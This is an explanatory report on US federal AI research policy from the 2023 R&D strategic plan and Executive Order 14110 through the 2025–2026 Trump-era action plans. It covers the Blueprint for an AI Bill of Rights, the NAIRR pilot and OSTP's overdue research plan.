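The first three came before the plan. The patent study finished only a month after the plan's release, so the offices must have started it earlier, and the Veterans Affairs summit was already an annual event. The last three appear to be new, but the council does not say that Strategy 9 prompted any of them. NSF had made a similar deal with Australia before the strategy existed, so it might well have made the Italian one anyway. The strategy may have given agencies a reason to collect and report their foreign work, but it probably caused little of that work.

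A few entries describe concrete results. DARPA took its tools for detecting synthetic media to an INTERPOL working group, where investigators need to tell AI-generated images from pictures of real victims. The tools produced a result in seconds, while manual review can take up to an hour per image. Other entries have only a loose connection to the strategy. The National Nuclear Security Administration cited agreements with France and Japan whose stated purpose is to develop safe energy sources. Veterans Affairs included a domestic training platform because the Australian Army and the Canadian Parliament had expressed interest in it.

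The State Department has no entry in the report, although it signed the European arrangement, sponsors the Fulbright Program and supplied two of the plan's writers. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether anyone created the proposed AI tracks. The report also lists nothing about keeping advanced AI from rivals, which is mostly the job of export-control officials, not research agencies.

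The State Department's main contribution came two months later, in September 2024. AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024) announced the publication of the Global AI Research Agenda and a playbook on AI in global development. The agenda recommends "principles, priorities, and practices" for AI research and is meant to help advance the United Nations' development goals. It closely fits the fourth line of effort, but it was produced because Executive Order 14110 had called for such a document. It came out four months before the administration ended, which left little time to act on it.

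### US policy since 2025

The Trump administration has kept the idea of working with allies but now ties it much more closely to national security. This is clearest in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which prioritizes military and other national security uses of AI and lists "leveraging ally and partner capabilities" as one of five means of carrying out the strategy. It was released on 18 August and was the first document with this title since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026).

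Parts of the 2026 document resemble Strategy 9. According to Decode39's *Washington wants to shape the global sci-tech competition*, the administration wants to set technology standards with like-minded partners and keep attracting foreign talent. But the reason for cooperating has changed. The 2023 committee wanted partners for research on floods, disease and crops as well as security, while the 2026 document describes allies' science as a "force multiplier" for the United States. The document is about national security research, so the absence of floods and crops does not prove that the administration opposes civilian projects.

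The larger change for researchers may be how the government screens them. Willrich reported that the administration proposes more scrutiny of foreign investments, companies and personnel involved in research, and names China as a threat. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the strategy also calls for "automated research security vetting" of proposals for agency funding and continuous monitoring of the projects that win it. The 2023 committee had left agencies to weigh such risks for themselves. If agencies apply the new checks to all their grants, a program like the one with CSIRO would have to pass them before any money went out, even though Australia is a close ally.

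## How was the plan tied to the AI Bill of Rights and the 2023 executive order, and what remains of it?

The committee built part of the 2023 plan around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP had published seven months earlier. The plan was tied much less closely to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed five months after the plan came out. The order's sections on safety and research do not mention the plan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration then promised a new research plan, which it does not appear to have published by early December 2026.

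### The Blueprint's five protections

The Blueprint describes what people should be able to expect when an automated system helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. The committee did not assign research to each protection, so the pairings in the last column are approximate.

| Protection | What people should be able to expect | Related research in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
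| Safe and effective systems | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards | How much testing is enough, and how to test large systems |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | No unjustified difference in treatment by race, sex, disability and similar traits | Measures of bias, and tools to find it in training data |
| Data privacy | Limits on data collection and a say in how others use the data | Ways to analyze data without exposing individuals |
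| Notice and explanation | Knowing that a system is in use and how it affected the outcome | Explanations that are accurate and that users understand |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | A person to turn to if the system fails or they want to opt out | Human oversight, and when people should take back control |

OSTP stated at the front of the Blueprint that it was non-binding and did not change any law, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The National Science and Technology Council worded the 2023 plan carefully, writing that everyone "should be entitled" to the five protections. Some of these protections overlap with binding laws, such as the bans on discrimination in hiring and lending, but those laws predate the Blueprint.

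### What the committee did with them

In Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal effects, the committee proposed treating the protections as "design objectives, system properties, or requirements." Developers would build them in from the start instead of looking for harm after release. For privacy, engineers can use a technique called differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to results so that the output reveals very little about any one person. They can set a mathematical limit on what leaks and check that the system stays within it, but it is much harder to measure whether a system is "effective" or "fair."

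The protections can also conflict. A lender that wants to check its system for racial bias needs to know or estimate applicants' race, but a strict privacy rule might stop it from collecting that information. The committee acknowledged such trade-offs and wanted research on designs that handle several values at once.

The Blueprint is less closely tied to Strategy 6, on standards and tests. The plan's summary describes evaluation methods "informed by" the Blueprint and by NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the chapter uses only the framework. In the 2020 AI Initiative Act, Congress had told NIST to write this framework, which organizations can use voluntarily to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

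The committee named the Blueprint and the framework as examples of the documents to which it left regulation, but neither of them regulates anyone.

### From a right to an explanation to a research program

Under the Blueprint's fourth protection, a bank that uses an AI system to reject a loan application, for example, should tell the applicant that it used the system and explain why the application was rejected. Giving notice is easy, but explaining the decision is a research problem, and the committee spread that work across several strategies.

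The bank first has to find out why the model produced that result. This is hard with deep learning because the result depends on a huge number of numerical settings. Strategy 3 covers this technical work, and Strategy 1 adds research on explaining the outputs of foundation models.

The applicant then has to understand the explanation. A list of the model's most influential variables might satisfy an engineer but be useless to someone who wants to know whether paying off a credit card would help. The committee called this interpretability and wanted research on who needs an explanation, in what setting, and how best to communicate it. It cited psychological findings that people overestimate how well others understand them, which suggests that developers are poor judges of how clear their own explanations are.

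Too much detail can also overwhelm users, a problem the committee raised under Strategy 2. It listed the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as an open question under Strategy 4. The bank may have to choose between a simpler model it can explain and a more accurate one it can't. The bank's regulator would also need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The field did not use the words "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently, so Strategy 6 includes agreeing on definitions as well as developing measures.

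The plan's most useful contribution to the Blueprint is probably that the committee identified many of the problems researchers would have to solve before people could have the protections OSTP had said they deserve.

### The May 2023 announcement and the order

The White House released the plan on 23 May 2023, together with a Department of Education report on AI in teaching and a request for public comments on national AI priorities. This request was separate from the one that had informed the plan. It covered all of AI policy, including rights, jobs and national security, and the administration said the answers would help it write a National AI Strategy. Comments were due by 7 July, but no strategy of that name seems to have followed. The main result of that year's policy work was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October.

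Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight principles and a long list of tasks for agencies. A few passages refer directly to earlier work. In the civil rights principle, Biden promised to build on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. The order also uses the definition of AI from the 2020 AI Initiative Act and directs NSF to follow the recommendations of the NAIRR task force.

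The first six sections of the 2023 executive order, which cover safety, innovation and workers, don't mention the 2023 plan. They also don't name the Select Committee or the National AI Initiative Office, although the passages on research would have been the natural place to do so.

The plan and the order share many aims. The committee had recommended more research on red teaming, and Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for it. The committee wanted more places to test AI systems, and Biden told the Energy Department to plan some. He also told the department to build foundation models for science. That instruction is a more likely reason than the plan for the department's call for proposals for such models in February 2024.

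The order was much more forceful than the plan. It named the official responsible for each task and usually set a deadline. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Spending on the National AI Research Institutes fell in 2024, even though Biden's order called for at least four new institutes within 540 days, on top of the 25 already funded. That deadline passed in April 2025, three months after the order had ended.

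The order also gave the Blueprint some force inside the government. In it, Biden told OMB to draw on the Blueprint and NIST's framework in setting minimum practices for agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB's rules, issued in March 2024, included requirements to tell people about the use of AI and give them a way to have a person reconsider a harmful decision. These requirements generally applied to federal agencies, such as a benefits office, but the Blueprint still imposed no such duty on private companies such as banks.

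In its July 2024 progress report, the National Science and Technology Council organized agencies' work by the plan's nine strategies and presented it as support for the Blueprint and the order. Boxes in the report mark research progress that supported the order. They show where the plan and the order overlapped, but they are weak evidence that the order caused the work, because agencies had good reason to present existing projects as a response to the president's new priorities.

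### Did the White House AI Council replace the committee?

The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate how agencies developed and carried out AI policy, including the tasks the order assigned. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it. Its members included most of the cabinet and the heads of OSTP, OMB and NSF.

The new council outranked the Select Committee, where undersecretaries represented Commerce and Energy. It also took over some of the committee's work. The 2023 plan had described the committee as addressing "national and international policy matters that cut across agency boundaries," but after October 2023 that was mainly the new council's job.

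The committee seems to have kept its role in research. Its leaders were still in place in July 2024, when the MLAI Subcommittee helped produce the progress report. That report's cover lists the subcommittees and the working group but not the Select Committee, which was listed on the plan's cover. The senior officials may have become less involved, or a progress report may not have needed the committee's name.

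### NAIRR, from task force to pilot

NAIRR is the clearest example of a project carried from the Act into the plan and the order. In January 2023, the task force required by Congress proposed a national system costing $2.6 billion over six years.

The committee adopted the task force's proposal in Strategy 5, partly to keep unequal access to computing power from skewing AI research. The proposal would give researchers access to a mix of government machines and commercial cloud services, along with data, places to test systems, and training. The committee gave it official support but no budget or start date.

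The 2023 executive order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot and other agencies 45 days to report what they could contribute, according to the Federal Register. NSF started the pilot on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline, with 10 other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and other partners. The pilot relied heavily on computing time and other resources that the partners donated, because Congress had not funded the full system.

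The pilot continued after the order that created it ended. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the Trump administration's main AI policy document in a Georgetown University archive, recommends giving researchers more access to private-sector computing, models and data through the pilot. It also calls for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability." NSF invited proposals for an operations center later in 2025. Both administrations supported the project, but 18 months after its launch it was still a pilot, and Congress had not passed a law to make it permanent.

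### What Trump revoked and what he left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council. Three days later he signed a new order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. It called for an AI action plan within 180 days and a review of what agencies had done under the old order. OMB replaced its rules for agencies in April. For high-impact uses of AI, the new rules still require testing, human oversight and a way to appeal.

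The review did not cover the 2023 plan, because the committee had written it under the 2020 AI Initiative Act before Biden issued his order. The plan was therefore not formally repealed, but this made little practical difference, since agencies can ignore a plan that is still in place. The Blueprint also had no binding provisions to revoke.

The administration soon moved to replace the plan. On 29 April 2025, NITRD's coordination office, acting on behalf of OSTP, gave the public one month to suggest how to rewrite it for the next three to five years. The request emphasized American dominance in AI, economic and national security, and research that suits the federal government's particular role.

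The AI Action Plan followed in July. OSTP director Michael Kratsios, White House adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, wrote it, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown research center. The Action Plan covers much more than research and isn't a successor to the 2023 plan. It does recommend publishing "a new National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan," according to the text reproduced by AGORA. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which implies keeping the framework in an edited form.

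The White House also sets research priorities through a memo that OSTP and OMB send to agency heads every year. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the September 2025 memo put those two fields at the top of the list for the 2027 budget. The 2024 edition, issued under Biden, had included "trustworthy" AI among several other technologies. These memos can influence spending more directly than the plan, because agencies receive them while preparing their budget requests. They do not replace a research plan, since they give much less detail about which problems within AI need work.

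Funding for AI may also grow while funding for science overall shrinks. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the president's senior science adviser told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, whereas the 2023 plan was mainly about research on AI itself.

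### Where the committee and the legal duty stand

The 2020 AI Initiative Act still requires an interagency committee and a research plan. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a 14 January hearing, lists reauthorizing the Act among the legislation the hearing was meant to inform. Congress was therefore considering how to extend the program, and the charter does not suggest ending it.

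It is less clear whether the Select Committee is still active. Kratsios told the House hearing that the White House was coordinating the Action Plan across the government, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The National AI Initiative Office has also become less visible. It used to share the annual budget supplement with NITRD, but the running title of NITRD's 2026 edition names only the computing program. AI.gov, once the Initiative's website, is now titled *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* and lists his executive orders. The committee may still meet, since most of its work was never public, but it no longer seems central to federal AI policy.

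The three-year limit for updating the research plan ran out in May 2026. If OSTP has not published a new edition, the update is about seven months late. The 2023 edition was late too, so the delay does not show that OSTP has given up on the update. The current administration has asked the public how to rewrite the plan, but the Biden committee's text still appears to be the latest edition that the Act requires.

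### The other AI plan that OSTP owes

Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported on 20 August that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan. This plan is separate from the overdue research plan. In the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), OSTP and the National Security Council promised more detailed plans for each of 14 critical technologies, one of which is AI and autonomy. These plans are supposed to show how the United States can gain an advantage in each field and how competitors might respond. As MeriTalk noted, the strategy sets no deadline for them.

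OSTP could try to meet both obligations with one document, but the Act's plan has to guide AI research across the government, including in health, agriculture and education, while the strategy is about national security.

Some of the 2023 plan's research topics are still on the new list. The White House included privacy-preserving machine learning, defenses against attacks on AI, and "interpretability and control" among its 12 AI subfields. It also warned that artificial general intelligence could bring new threats, but it was concerned with rivals and strategic surprise, while the 2023 committee had written about existential risk. None of the subfields is about bias or explaining a decision to the person it affects. The White House describes the subfields as examples, so the promised AI plan could still include both topics.
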